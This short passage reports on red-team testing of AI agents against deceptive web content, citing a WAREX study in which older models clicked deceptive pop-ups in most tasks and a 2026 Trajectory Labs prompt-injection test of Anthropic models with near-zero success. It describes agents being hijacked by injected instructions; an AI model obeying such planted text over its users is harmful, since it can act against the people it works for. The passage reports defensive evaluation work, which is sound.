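Deceptive web pages easily misled older models. In *WAREX* (2025), three models did 112 web tasks in which a deceptive pop-up appeared, and clicked on it in 87% to 98% of them. Newer models seem much harder to hijack. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on Anthropic's latest models, and none succeeded with auto mode on. Even with all of Claude Code's permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection in this test. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, however, and attacks tailored to the current models might succeed more often.
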